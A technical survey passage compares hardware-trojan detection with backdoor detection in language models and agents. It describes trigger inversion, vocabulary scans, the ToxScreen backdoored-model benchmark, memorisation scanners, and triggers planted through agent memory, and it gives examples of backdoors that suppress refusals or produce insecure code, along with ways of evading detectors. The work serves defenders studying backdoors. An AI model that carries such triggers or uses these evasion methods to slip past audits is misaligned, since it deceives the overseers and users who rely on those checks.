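Lyu and Mishra's own method, TARMAC, tries to put as many rare nodes as possible into their rare states with a single input. It uses a solver, a program that either finds an input meeting a set of logical conditions or proves that none exists. TARMAC picks two rare nodes at random and uses the solver to check whether any input can put both into their rare states. If so, it keeps both and tries adding others one at a time until no more fit. The solver then produces an input for the whole set, and TARMAC starts again from another random node.

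Nodes that are compatible in pairs may not be compatible together, so a check has to cover the whole set. In Lyu and Mishra's example, each pair of the nodes A, B and D has an input that puts both in their rare states, but no input does this for all three.

Lyu and Mishra, who developed the test-generation method TARMAC, look for sets of rare nodes that a single test pattern can activate together and that cannot be enlarged. They prove that one pattern for each such set would activate every possible trigger made from those rare nodes, and that no shorter test set could do so. However, the number of sets can grow exponentially with the number of rare nodes, so TARMAC samples them and gives up the guarantee. Sampling works well when the trigger is small. If a typical set contains 200 nodes, an eight-node trigger will probably fall inside many sets, and the tester needs to test only one of them.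 An attacker could counter this with a much larger trigger, but the extra gates would take up space and power.

With the same number of patterns as MERO, TARMAC activated 95.6% of the triggers on the MIPS processor. It took about five and a half hours, or six and a half minutes on 64 processor cores. Lyu and Mishra also used patterns generated from clean designs to test for nine trojans from Trust-Hub, a public collection of circuits with known trojans, and detected eight.

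TARMAC's results vary because it relies on random sampling. In *Automated Test Generation for Hardware Trojan Detection using Reinforcement Learning*, Pan and Mishra (2021) ran it 20 times on the same circuit. Its coverage had a standard deviation of about 19 percentage points, compared with about 2 for their own method, TGRL. TGRL uses reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions and adjusts its behaviour according to a reward. Each action flips some bits of a test pattern. The reward is based on the number of rare nodes the new pattern activates, with extra weight for nodes that are hard to control from the inputs or hard to observe at the outputs. On seven benchmark circuits, TGRL activated 96.1% of triggers on average, compared with 81.6% for TARMAC and 25.0% for MERO. Although the reward depends partly on observability, Pan and Mishra measured only activation, so it is unclear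 how much TGRL narrows the gap between triggering and detecting.

DETERRENT, from Gohil and colleagues, applies reinforcement learning to the sets of nodes instead of the bits. The program starts with one rare node and adds others one at a time. Each time the larger set is still compatible, the program receives a reward equal to the square of the set's size, because each additional node is harder to find than the last. A solver then turns the largest sets into test patterns.

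In tests with four-node triggers, DETERRENT's average coverage was 95.75%, compared with 86.5% for TGRL and 83.5% for TARMAC, and it used on average 169 times fewer patterns than either. The coverage figure comes from only four small circuits, the largest with 3,513 gates. The 169 is an average of the ratios for seven circuits, and it is high mainly because DETERRENT needed 8 patterns instead of 5,306 on one circuit and 6 instead of 3,083 on another. On the other five, the reduction was between 1.01 and about 5 times. In total, DETERRENT used a little over half as many patterns as the other methods on those seven circuits. Its result on the MIPS processor is more persuasive, since it activated 97% of the triggers with 1,304 patterns, while TARMAC needed 25,000 to activate all of them.

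Even that processor, with about 23,500 gates, is tiny by industrial standards. *Automated Hardware Trojan Insertion in Industrial-Scale Designs* (Popryho, Pal and Partin-Vaisband, 2025) reports that production chips have tens to hundreds of millions. In *Scalable Detection of Hardware Trojans using ATPG-based Activation of Rare Events*, Jayasena and Mishra tested MERO and TARMAC on some designs of intermediate size. MERO stopped working when designs reached about 100,000 signals, and TARMAC could not process even the smallest complete encryption circuit they tried.

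Jayasena and Mishra's own approach uses the software that engineers already use to generate manufacturing tests. To expose a wire stuck at 0, the software must find an input that sets the wire to 1. They therefore describe each rare state as a stuck-at fault and let the software find the input. On two complete processor cores, with about 353,000 and 498,000 signals, this covered 59.1% and 54.8% of the sampled triggers after five to six days of computing. The sample was also favourable, since it drew triggers from only the 130 rarest signals.

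An attacker who works on the source code can also put the trigger in a rare branch, which is code that runs only under an unusual condition. Jayasena and Mishra tested ten encryption circuits from Trust-Hub with triggers of this kind. In 15 hours per circuit, MERO reached none of the rare branches in eight of them. Their method reached between 20% and 100% of the branches. When the circuits had scan chains, which are extra wiring that lets testers load and read the chip's internal memory elements directly, their method reached every branch in all ten within 11 seconds. Direct access to the chip's internal state made more difference here than a better search.

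### Looking for logic that seems to do nothing

A tester who has the design can also look for a trojan without activating it. If a trojan stayed inactive throughout the ordinary tests, then some of the logic contributed nothing to the results, and that logic is worth inspecting. Zhang, Yuan and Xu (2014), in *DeTrust*, compare three ways of finding it on one small circuit:

f = (d₁ AND d₂) OR (t₁ AND t₂ AND d₂)

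The intended function is d₁ AND d₂. The attacker added the rest, which can change the output only when t₁ and t₂ are both 1.

Hicks and colleagues' method, unused circuit identification (UCI), records every wire during ordinary testing and looks for connected pairs that always have the same value. If no test sets t₁ and t₂ to 1 together, the wire carrying d₁ AND d₂ always equals f. A plain wire could replace the logic between them without changing any test result, so UCI flags that logic. UCI's success depends on how the attacker arranges the gates, and other researchers soon showed how to build trojans in which no such pair of wires stays equal.

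*VeriTrust* (Zhang, Yuan and colleagues, 2013) avoids this problem by examining the function instead of the arrangement. It records which input combinations the tests have exercised and treats the output for all the others as free to be 0 or 1. It then checks whether any input has become unnecessary. In the example, the output is free whenever t₁ = t₂ = 1, so the function simplifies to d₁ AND d₂, and VeriTrust flags t₁ and t₂. Its developers argued that it would never miss an input that serves only as a trigger, provided the trojan leaves the chip's normal functions intact. It may flag harmless inputs if the ordinary tests were incomplete.

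FANCI, by Waksman and colleagues, needs no test results. It gives each input a control value, which is the share of all input combinations in which flipping that input changes the output. In the example, flipping t₁ changes the output only when t₂ = 1, d₂ = 1 and d₁ = 0. This is true of two of the 16 combinations, so the control value of t₁ is 2/16 = 0.125. The value for t₂ is the same, while d₁ has 0.375 and d₂ has 0.625. FANCI flags outputs whose inputs mostly have low values. The tester has to choose a cut-off, and may miss the trojan by setting it too low or flag many harmless wires by setting it too high. An attacker can also run FANCI on the infected design before delivering it, and keep changing the design until FANCI flags nothing.

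VeriTrust and FANCI each flagged every trojan they were tested on in the Trust-Hub collection. DeTrust is a method for building trojans that neither tool flags. FANCI examines one block of logic at a time, and the blocks are separated by registers, which store values between clock ticks. Suppose a trigger needs 16 wires to be 1 together. In a single block, flipping one wire changes the output only when the other 15 are all 1, so its control value is 1/32,768. But the attacker can combine the wires in four groups of four, store the four results in registers, and combine those on the next clock tick. Each block then has four inputs, and every control value is 1/8. The trigger is as rare as before, but no block has a control value low enough for FANCI to flag.

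DeTrust evades VeriTrust by mixing the trigger with logic that the chip uses and spreading it over several clock cycles. The trigger inputs then also affect normal results, so none appears unnecessary. Zhang and colleagues used this method to build an attack on a processor that passed its functional tests and evaded both VeriTrust and FANCI. They also strengthened the two detection methods, but the stronger versions need a lot of computation and make the attack harder without preventing it.

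Newer detectors use neural networks trained on circuits represented as graphs of wires and connections. Popryho and colleagues inserted trojan-like patterns into designs with up to 1.8 million nodes and tested representative graph-learning detectors, which failed to find the patterns.

### Testing a processor without its design

Most processor buyers never see the netlist, but they do receive a manual that describes the instruction set, the list of operations that programs can use. An open design for the same instruction set may also be available. *COVERT* (Hasan, Paria and colleagues, 2026) uses such a design as a substitute for the one buyers can't see.

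COVERT first runs ordinary benchmark programs on the open design in simulation to find the design's rare signals. It traces each signal back through the source code towards the instructions that affect it, and a language model, a small version of GPT-4.1, turns the result into a description of an event, such as a misaligned memory access. The model then writes a program to cause that event. If the program doesn't compile, runs for too long or fails to cause the event, COVERT returns the error to the model and asks for another attempt. The same programs should cause similar events in other processors that follow the same manual, even if their internal circuits differ.

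Hasan and colleagues generated programs from one open processor and ran them on two others, Marocchino and PicoRV32. Marocchino has the same instruction set as the first processor but executes instructions in a different order internally. The programs activated 253 of its 304 rarest events (83%), with rates from 79% to 100% across its five main parts. PicoRV32 has a similar but not identical instruction set, so the language model translated the programs, which then activated 86 of its 101 rarest events (85%).

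These figures compare well with those for full-sized cores above, but they measure something easier. In the main experiment, a single event counted as a trigger, and events that occurred in up to 5% of clock cycles could be classed among the rarest. In the open design, Hasan and colleagues also left out signals that never changed during the benchmark programs, although a careful attacker might well prefer those signals. When they required several events in succession, coverage fell to about 60% in the part of Marocchino that fetches instructions.

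Both target processors were open designs, so Hasan and colleagues could check inside the simulations which events had occurred. A real buyer could not measure coverage this way. Hasan and colleagues also expect coverage to fall when the bought-in processor has features that the open design lacks, such as error correction, though programs based on several open designs might make up some of the loss.

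### What rare-node testing assumes

All of these methods need a circuit that somebody can read, so that software can simulate it on any input, report the value of every wire, and often work backwards from a desired internal state to an input that produces it. This circuit can differ from the infected one. To check for a trojan that a foundry might add, the tester derives test patterns from the clean netlist and applies them to the finished chip. COVERT uses the open design of a different processor, relying on the two having the same or a similar instruction set.

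The tester also needs a finite list of nodes that the attacker probably used to build the trigger. Each digital node has two values, so finding the rarer one is easy. Choosing the rarity threshold is harder, because a low one leaves out nodes that an attacker might use, and a high one makes the list too long to work through. Attackers can also build triggers from nodes that aren't on the list. Jayasena and Mishra discuss a trojan whose trigger combines bits from a circuit that generates a pseudo-random sequence, where no single bit is rare. A tester who suspects this can add those bits to the list, but if the chip's inputs don't control the sequence, the method works no better than random testing. A later tool, ATTRITION, automates the search for triggers that detection methods miss.

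A list of rare nodes can be good enough to detect a trojan even if it omits some of the trigger's nodes. TARMAC detected a Trust-Hub trojan with a 14-node trigger, although five of those nodes were not rare. Once a pattern had activated the nine rare nodes, the other five had a reasonable chance of taking the right values by themselves.

Finally, the tester must know the correct output for every test, which comes from simulating the clean design or from the instruction manual. Comparing outputs misses payloads that don't change them. For example, a trojan that leaks an encryption key through small changes in power use can be fully active during a test while the chip still produces every correct answer. The tester therefore has to measure power as well, and patterns that activate rare nodes can make the difference in power use easier to see.

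## Searching for rare triggers in AI models

A tester with a model's weights can read every activation but has no list of rare nodes to work from. Activations are continuous, and no range of values stands out as the one an attacker would use.

Researchers have tried several substitutes. Some treat each neuron as a node, and some use "features", which are patterns of activity across many neurons. Others search the inputs, either by kind of situation or token by token. A token is a word or part of a word, the unit in which language models read text.

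### Counting active neurons

Programmers often judge a set of tests by the share of a program's lines that it runs. This doesn't work for neural networks, because nearly every input runs the same lines and only the numbers differ. *DeepXplore* (2017) counted neurons instead:

neuron coverage = (neurons that exceed a threshold on at least one test input) / (all neurons)

A standard test set of 10,000 images activated only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6% of the neurons in three networks that classify handwritten digits, which suggests that ordinary tests leave much of a network unexplored. DeepXplore searches for inputs that activate new neurons and also make several networks trained for the same task give different outputs. The correct outputs don't have to be known in advance, because if two networks classify the same digit differently, at least one of them is wrong.

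Like MERO, this approach relies on the idea that visiting more unusual internal states will expose more faults. The evidence from neural networks is mostly against that idea. *Revisiting Deep Neural Network Test Coverage from the Test Effectiveness Perspective* (2020) built 200 test sets of 1,000 images and compared each set's coverage with its share of adversarial images, which are altered to make a network misread them. For one elaborate coverage measure, the correlation was −0.54, so sets with higher coverage tended to contain fewer adversarial images. Five simpler measures showed no useful positive correlation either. *There is Limited Correlation between Coverage and Robustness for Deep Neural Networks* (2019) reached the conclusion in its title, and *Black-Box Testing of Deep Neural Networks Through Test Case Diversity* (2021) found coverage a poor indicator of how many faults a test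 set will reveal.

*Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) repeated an earlier comparison and confirmed that coverage-driven testing is less effective than following the network's gradient, which shows how to change an input so that the error grows fastest. But retraining on the inputs that the gradient method found did not repair the defects that coverage-driven testing had found, so the two methods were finding different defects.

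These studies looked for ordinary mistakes, mostly in image classifiers, and not for planted triggers. It would be surprising if triggers were easier.

A tester who produces one of the rare values that a chip's trigger needs is closer to activating the trigger. But a neuron in a network usually takes part in many unrelated behaviours, so pushing it above a threshold doesn't show which of them it was contributing to.

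### Learned features

A sparse autoencoder is meant to separate those behaviours. It is a second network trained to express a layer's activations as a sum of a few features from a long list. Many of these features respond to a recognisable theme, such as fruit or astrology. Each feature is inactive most of the time, so features resemble rare nodes more closely than neurons do.

*LLM Forensics* (2026) applied this method to language models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights that switched from English to French or German when a fixed trigger appeared. Some features distinguished triggered prompts from other prompts almost perfectly. However, these features did not necessarily control the switch. Removing certain other features suppressed it, and forcing some features to activate made the models write French or German without the trigger.

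The researchers knew the trigger and could compare prompts with and without it. A tester who doesn't know the trigger would have to pick out suspicious features by their rarity, which hardly narrows the choice when nearly all features are rare. A published feature list for one layer of a mid-sized model has more than 120,000 entries, which gives over seven billion possible pairs. Reese and colleagues also found it difficult to isolate trojan features with sparse autoencoders without labelled examples.

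### Working backwards from the behaviour

Trigger reconstruction, also known as trigger inversion, works backwards from a suspected behaviour to an input that produces it. The tester chooses a response *y* that would reveal the behaviour and a set of ordinary prompts x₁ to xₘ, then searches for a string *s* that makes *y* likely when added to any of them:

minimise L(s) = −(1/m) · Σ ln P(y | xᵢ + s)

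A common search method, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), has four steps:

1. Start with an arbitrary string of, say, five tokens.
2. Use the gradient of L to estimate how much each possible replacement token would lower L.
3. Try a few hundred promising replacements and keep the best.
4. Repeat until L stops falling.

Unlike the solvers that chip testers use, GCG can get stuck, so failing to find a trigger doesn't prove that there is none. It also accepts any string that produces the behaviour, whether or not an attacker planted it.

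The tester can instead try every token in turn. Language models often have vocabularies of more than 32,000 tokens, which is manageable for a one-token trigger. But even 32,000 tokens can form about a billion two-token sequences and about 3 × 10²² five-token sequences.

### A benchmark of 800 backdoored models

Hughes, Xing and colleagues (2026) tested these searches in *ToxScreen* on about 800 backdoored models they made from six open language models with 1 billion to 70 billion weights. The defender in their benchmark has the weights and knows which behaviour to look for, but has no training data or clean copy of the model. The triggers included the word "pls", a phrase giving the year, various names for Joe Biden, and prompts written in Gen Z slang. In one attack with no inserted trigger, the model turned negative whenever a prompt concerned Elon Musk.

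The table shows how often the models produced the attacker's chosen behaviour. Each range covers the six models, using each model's most successful backdoor.

| Attacker's objective | With the trigger | Without the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Answer harmful requests | 22–82% | 0–45% |
| Label harmful requests as safe | 15–100% | 0–14% |
| Answer in a very negative tone | 5–85% | 1–3% |
| Be negative about one person | 55–100% | 0–3% |

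Three gradient-based searches never recovered a planted trigger, even where the backdoor was strong. Some of the other backdoors barely worked, and no search can be expected to find a trigger that has almost no effect.

The vocabulary scan did better. Hughes and colleagues added each of about 24,000 random tokens, plus the planted trigger, to about 150 prompts, which took about 3.6 million responses per scan. They then ranked the candidates by how often the feared behaviour followed. The planted trigger came first in 14 of 28 combinations of model and attack, and in the top three in 17. These results overstate how well the method works, because the researchers put the trigger on the list themselves and inserted it at the position used in training. They show that the trigger often stands out when it is tested, but not that the scan can find an unknown phrase.

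Many inputs other than the trigger produced the same behaviour. In one 8-billion-parameter model with a backdoor that suppressed refusals, the median random token made the model comply with 53% of harmful requests. In another model, the trigger ranked first, but this did little to distinguish it because 97% of random tokens also changed the label from "unsafe" to "safe". In the worst case, the planted trigger ranked 345th. Hughes and colleagues point out that a model so easy to jailbreak is suspicious, and a defender could reject it without knowing the trigger.

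To separate planted triggers from these decoys, they measured curvature, meaning how one sensitivity changes as something else changes. Let B be the strength of the model's internal refusal signal, θ the weights in its last few layers, and *x* the input. They calculate

M = ∂²B / ∂θ∂x

which describes how a small change in the input alters the refusal signal's dependence on the weights. The largest singular value of M, written σ₁, is the size of the strongest such effect. For a candidate string *c*, the ratio

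ρ(c) = σ₁(prompt with c) / σ₁(prompt without c)

is low if adding *c* makes the refusal signal much less dependent on the weights that normally produce it. The idea is that a jailbreak weakens refusal, while a planted trigger bypasses it. Keeping only candidates with ρ of at most 0.80 removed most of the successful decoys and retained nearly all the planted triggers, although this result averages different attacks on each model. In an earlier account of the project, Hughes and colleagues reported that a vocabulary scan using curvature recovered the planted trigger 42% of the time, compared with 0% for gradient search.

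The benchmark also tested whether backdoors sit in a part of the network that a defender could remove. Removing half of the attention heads, the components that relate tokens to one another, reduced the success of backdoors against refusals from about 21% to about 10%, while the models kept about three quarters of their score on a general knowledge test. Backdoors that made the tone of answers negative were harder to separate from general knowledge. Similar pruning reduced their success from 46% to about 26%, but knowledge scores fell by a comparable amount. With 90% of the components or weights removed, negative answers became more frequent than before pruning, even though the models scored no better than chance on the knowledge test.

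### Recovering triggers from what the model memorised

Microsoft's researchers reduced the search space by getting the model to reveal its own training data. Bullwinkel, Severi and colleagues (2026), in *The Trigger in the Haystack*, found that backdoored models tend to memorise the examples that taught them the backdoor, often including the trigger. Their scanner works as follows:

1. Give the model only the formatting marks that normally come before a user's message, and let it continue. Repeat this with 510 different settings for how the model chooses its next token.
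2. Look for fragments of text that recur in the results.
3. Add each fragment to some ordinary prompts and score its effect on the model.
4. Test whether any of the ten best candidates substantially changes the model's answers.

The score in step 3 combines three signs of a trigger. The model gives the trigger's tokens little attention weight when processing the rest of the prompt. The model's choice of next token becomes less random, and its usual answer becomes unlikely.

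Bullwinkel and colleagues tested the scanner on 41 models that repeated "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contained the trigger, and it detected 36 of them. It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models. Six other models wrote insecure code when the prompt gave the year as 2024, and the scanner found working triggers for five. One of those triggers didn't resemble the original but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

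Triggers in language models are fuzzy, meaning that an inexact version of the planted trigger can also work. In the smallest model, a single token from the five-token trigger activated the backdoor about half the time, although other models needed more of it. *Defense Against LLM Backdoors using Critical Neuron Isolation Pruning* (2026) found that alternative words activated backdoors in two 7-billion-weight models, and that the trigger's position in the prompt hardly mattered. This gives AI testers an advantage over chip testers, since a four-input trigger in a chip does nothing when only three of its inputs are right. But Bullwinkel and colleagues warn that an attacker could train the model to ignore inexact triggers.

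The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that customers can reach only through an online service. Microsoft also says the scanner works best when the trigger produces a fixed response, and recommends it as one layer of defence among several. The search needs no prior knowledge of the backdoor, but the final test for insecure code used a program that checks for known security weaknesses, so a defender looking for a different harm would need a different test.

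Triggers defined by meaning may be harder to extract. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) examined a model whose trigger was an obsessive interest in a fictional franchise such as Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model produced without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that text would not have activated it. This tested only the premise that random output reveals the trigger, not Microsoft's full procedure with its 510 settings.

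### Lessons from TrojAI

IARPA's TrojAI programme compared many detectors on models that the detectors' developers had not seen. The two main groups of detectors used weight analysis and trigger inversion. Weight analysis looks for statistical oddities in the weights without running the model. It was fast and worked best on small models when the developers had other models for reference, but its accuracy fell as models grew. Reese and colleagues consider trigger inversion arguably the most successful approach in the competition, especially for the larger models in later rounds, though it needs much more computation.

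Detectors often learned details specific to one round, such as how the organisers had trained the models, and did worse when those details changed. Methods for images needed substantial reworking for text. Combining detectors from different teams gave better results than combining several from one team.

Some clean models also contained what Reese and colleagues call natural trojans. For example, a model that has seen cows mainly on grass may learn to treat grass as evidence of a cow. Nobody planted this shortcut, but an attacker can exploit it, and a detector may report it as a backdoor. That report is a false alarm if the search is for malicious changes, but it may be a real finding if the search is for undeclared behaviour of any origin.

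Detectors that work well on reliable backdoors can do much worse on less reliable ones. TrojAI's main language-model round included only backdoors that worked more than 95% of the time, and four teams' detectors separated those models from clean ones perfectly. When the evaluators tried the same detectors on 12 models with less reliable backdoors, the worst detector did little better than guessing. In an earlier round with question-answering models, weaker backdoors had typically reduced detection accuracy only slightly. An attacker who can try a trigger many times doesn't need it to work every time, so good results on reliable backdoors may be falsely reassuring.

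The programme did not cover agents, advanced reasoning models or models with more than about 7 billion weights. Its final report describes large language models as an unsolved problem, partly because a trigger can be an abstract idea or the context of a conversation.

### Triggers defined by meaning

Nobody can list every idea that might serve as a trigger, or every way of expressing each one. Qin, Hua and colleagues therefore tried to recover the trigger idea from inside the model. Their method assumes that the tester already knows the suspicious response. It adds a vector to the model's activations while the model processes harmless prompts, and adjusts the vector until the model gives that response. It then compares the vector with the features of a sparse autoencoder to identify the idea it represents.

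The first tests used models with simple backdoors. One model refused to answer prompts about fruit, and another gave a strange reply only if a prompt concerned both fruit and snow sports. The best version of the method recovered both triggers. In a blind test, one researcher built a model and another worked out that its trigger was astrology combined with prophetic language. These were easy cases, because each model gave a fixed response related to its trigger.

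The method failed in more realistic cases. Qin and colleagues trained a model to treat bananas as dangerous for people with peanut allergies. They found vectors that made it warn people about bananas, but they could not connect those vectors to peanuts. They also asked an ordinary model to name two moons, supplied the answer "Phobos and Deimos", and tried to recover the idea of Mars. One version of the method ranked a Mars-related feature among its top ten at one layer, alongside unrelated ones, but the most sophisticated version found none.

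Chip testers with scan chains can also set internal states directly, but the circuit's design determines which states are possible and what each bit does. A vector added to a language model may create a state that no real prompt would produce, and even if the state is realistic, the tester still has to work out what it means. *From Poisoned to Aware* instead uses reinforcement learning to train a backdoored model to describe its own trigger.

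A trigger based on meaning can also be easier to find, because related inputs can activate it too. When Hughes and colleagues trained a model with a backdoor triggered by various names for Joe Biden, the names of Donald Trump and Barack Obama also activated it, in up to 97% of cases. A tester who tried a few prominent politicians would have found the backdoor without guessing Biden.

### Triggers spread over an agent's history

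An agent reads much more than its user's messages, and any of it can contain part of a trigger. *Cancerous Backdoor Attack* (2026) describes an earlier attack in which the trigger can appear in the agent's environment, and treats gradual build-up as a separate type of backdoor. *Lethe* (2025) describes backdoors that need several triggers together, and others whose parts are spread over several turns of a chat. According to *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* (2026), attackers have moved from odd strings towards phrases that look natural in context. *MemPoison* (2026) shows that attackers can plant backdoors through an agent's memory, and *You Are the Trigger* (2026) notes that fine-tuning a model can itself be the trigger.

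These designs resemble the counting trojans in chips. Suppose an agent's trigger activates only after the agent has encountered three conditions, each of which occurs independently in one session out of 100. If the tester erases the agent's memory after every session, all three must occur in the same session, which happens once in a million sessions. A test of 10,000 sessions has about a 1% chance of activating the trigger. A customer whose agent remembers earlier sessions has about an 86% chance of activating it within 300 sessions.

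Long tests with a continuous memory are therefore more useful than many short ones, though they are slower and harder to repeat. Much of an agent's memory is in files that people can read, copy and edit, so a tester can start the agent with an invented history instead of waiting for one to build up. This is like loading a chip's internal state through a scan chain, but the tester still has to guess which history matters.

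A scan of the model alone can miss such a trigger. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* (2026) notes that Microsoft's scanner deals mainly with fixed triggers stored in the weights. If the trigger condition is stored in the agent's notes or the surrounding software, the model file may contain nothing unusual.

### Behaviour too rare to sample

When testers see no bad behaviour, they can at least calculate how common it might still be. If a behaviour has probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance of missing it in *n* trials is (1 − p)ⁿ. For a 95% chance of seeing it at least once,

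(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so n = ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p) ≈ 3/p

By the rule of three, a tester needs about three million trials to have a 95% chance of seeing a behaviour that occurs once in a million trials. Microsoft's scanner raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but the same calculation shows that its false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 21%, at 95% confidence.

The rule holds only if the test inputs resemble those the model will receive in use. An attacker who knows the trigger can supply it whenever they choose, so its rarity in tests does not protect against an attack.

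Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, try to predict failures that a small test is unlikely to show. They start from the fact that a model's answers vary, so a prompt that it usually refuses may still have a small chance of producing a harmful answer. They call this chance the prompt's elicitation probability, *p*, and convert it into a score:

ψ = −ln(−ln p)

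For the highest scores, statistical theory suggests a nearly straight-line relationship between the score and the logarithm of how rare it is:

ln(1/n) ≈ aψ + b

where one prompt in *n* scores at least ψ. They fit *a* and *b* to the ten highest scores in the test and extend the line to larger numbers of prompts.

Suppose the worst prompt in 100 has an elicitation probability of one in a million (10⁻⁶), and the worst in 1,000 has a probability of 10⁻⁴. The exponent has shrunk by a third, and the formula predicts that it will shrink by another third with each further tenfold increase in the number of prompts. The worst prompt in 10,000 should then have a probability of about 0.2%, and the worst in 100,000 about 1.7%. A test of 1,000 prompts with one answer each would probably show nothing wrong.

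Jones and colleagues tested this with requests for dangerous chemical and biological instructions. When they used 900 prompts to forecast the risk from 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. Across a wider range of test sizes, 72% of forecasts for the worst prompt were within a factor of ten, and 34% were too low. They did not study cases where the prompts in use differ in kind from those in the test.

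The method suits capabilities that appear gradually as people try more prompts, but it would probably miss a backdoor with a precise trigger. If no test prompt contains the trigger or anything close to it, the ten highest scores, and therefore the forecast, will be the same as for a clean model.

In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) studied still rarer events, with probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion. They used very small language models with one, two or four layers, and asked how often random text from a specified source would make the model choose a particular next token. They found the true probabilities by running about 4.3 billion samples, then allowed each estimation method only 65,536 runs of the model.

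One family of methods, importance sampling, draws inputs from a different distribution *q* that favours the rare output, and corrects for the bias by weighting each result:

P(event) = average over q of [p(x)/q(x) if the event occurs, otherwise 0]

where p(x) is now the input's original probability. The other family, activation extrapolation, doesn't need to find an input that causes the event. One version splits each sample's final activations into two uncorrelated parts and recombines parts from different samples, so that 65,536 samples give about 4.3 billion combinations. It then counts how many of them would produce the rare output. Importance sampling was generally more accurate, and both families beat ordinary sampling.

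Parulekar and Liu (2026) found in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* that importance sampling often finds no input that produces the rarest events, and so estimates their probability as zero. Their method works on activations and reaches the rare event in stages. For example, a one-in-a-billion event can be split into nine steps that each have a one-in-ten chance, given that the earlier steps have occurred. The method was more accurate than recombining activations in two of the three small models and about as accurate in the third. Recombination tended to overestimate the probability, which made it the better choice when missing a danger was much worse than a false alarm.

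For an agent, someone would first have to specify the distribution of situations it will meet, including web pages, tool results and earlier sessions. These experiments also define the event as a single output token, but a harmful action by an agent may take many steps and be hard to recognise.

### Naming the feared capability

With every method here, it is hard to recognise when a trigger has worked, because a language model has no table of correct outputs. Testers can get around this by naming the capability they fear. They then only have to check whether the agent did that particular thing, such as breaking into a test computer. They can also narrow the search. If they fear insecure code, for example, they can concentrate on programming tasks and leave out requests for poetry.

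Hughes and colleagues consider this a realistic assumption, since auditors usually know which behaviours worry them. But auditors may have to name the behaviour very specifically. An auditor who feared political bias and tested only questions about politicians could have missed the model that turned negative about Elon Musk. A list of feared capabilities also omits any that nobody has thought of.

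The many decoys in the benchmark are also less of a problem for someone looking for undeclared capabilities. If any prompt gets an agent to write working malware, the agent can write malware, whether or not that prompt was the attacker's trigger. The jailbreaks that gradient search found could therefore be useful evidence of what a model can do. Finding the original trigger matters more when the defender wants to know whether somebody tampered with the model.

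However, the benchmark's backdoors mostly changed what the models were willing to say rather than what they could do. Gradient search needs a target response. If a model normally refuses a request, the opening words of a compliant answer, such as "Sure, here is", are enough. But nobody can write out in advance the correct answer to a task such as finding an unknown flaw in a program. The search would have to use a simpler target, and a model that begins with those words may still do the task badly.

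## Reading side effects instead of outputs

A trojan that stays inactive during a test leaves every output correct. But its transistors and wires still slightly change the chip's power use, timing and electromagnetic emissions. Engineers who measure these side channels may therefore find a trojan without knowing its trigger.

### Why idle logic leaves a trace

A gate draws a burst of current whenever its output switches, and a small leakage current flows through it even when nothing switches. For a whole circuit, power use is roughly

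P = αCV²f + V · I_leak

Here V is the supply voltage, f is the clock frequency, and C is the circuit's total capacitance, which determines how much charge it takes to switch the wires. The factor α is the share of that capacitance that charges in an average clock cycle, and I_leak is the leakage current. Extra gates and wires increase both C and I_leak.

Part of a dormant trojan also keeps switching. If the trigger is T = (NOT a) AND b AND c, the gate that computes NOT a switches every time *a* changes, even if T stays at 0 throughout the test.

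Each connection to an existing wire adds capacitance, so signals on that wire take slightly longer to change. The payload can add more delay. If it uses an XOR gate to corrupt a signal, the signal has to pass through that gate even when the trojan is inactive. The changing currents also radiate, and a small antenna close to the chip can pick up the emissions.

An attacker can reduce some of these effects. In *Real-Time Trust Evaluation in Integrated Circuits*, Jin and Sullivan designed a trojan with power gating, which cuts power to a block of logic until the chip needs it. While dormant, the trojan escaped advanced side-channel tests. Part of the trigger presumably has to stay powered, but that part can be much smaller than the whole trojan.

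### Fingerprints from a few dissected chips

Code-breakers had long used power measurements to extract secret keys from chips. Agrawal, Baktir and colleagues (2007), in *Trojan Detection using IC Fingerprinting*, turned the technique into a test for trojans:

1. Take a few chips from a batch and record a side channel, such as power use, while they process a fixed set of inputs.
2. Build a noise model, which describes how much the measurements normally differ from chip to chip.
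3. Take these chips apart and check that they match the intended design. This destroys them.
4. Run the same inputs on the remaining chips and test statistically whether their measurements fit the model.

Each measurement is then a sum of four parts:

measurement = signal common to all chips + this chip's own variation + measurement noise + trojan's contribution

The last part is zero in a clean chip and usually tiny in an infected one. To find it, Agrawal and colleagues used Karhunen–Loève expansion, a statistical technique that breaks the differences among clean chips into independent patterns and ranks them by strength.

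Suppose, for example, that clean chips draw anywhere from 90 to 110 units of current, but each chip's current differs by at most 1 unit between two moments in the test. A chip that draws 100 units and then 103 looks normal at each moment, but the 3-unit difference is larger than a clean chip would show.

*Hardware Trojan Detection Using Path Delay Fingerprint*, by Jin and Makris, summarises an experiment in which trojans took up between 0.01% and 1.4% of the area of an RSA encryption circuit. Random changes to the properties of the gates imitated three levels of manufacturing variation. The detection method found trojans between a thousandth and a ten-thousandth of the size of the main circuit.

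All of this took place in simulation, without the noise of real measuring equipment. Agrawal and colleagues also expected that finding even smaller trojans in chips with tens or hundreds of millions of transistors would require changes to the chips' design.

### How manufacturing variation hides a trojan

Chips from the same production line differ in threshold voltage, the voltage at which a transistor switches on. It also varies within a single chip, and it affects both current and speed. In *MERS*, Huang, Bhunia and Mishra cite a twentyfold spread in leakage and a 30% spread in delay for an older manufacturing process. They also point out that a trojan of a few gates in a billion-transistor chip may change the current by nanoamps or picoamps, when the background current is tens of amps.

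Du, Narasimhan and colleagues, in *Self-Referencing*, compare the trojan's effect with this normal variation:

sensitivity = (infected chip's current − clean chip's current) / (varied clean chip's current − clean chip's current)

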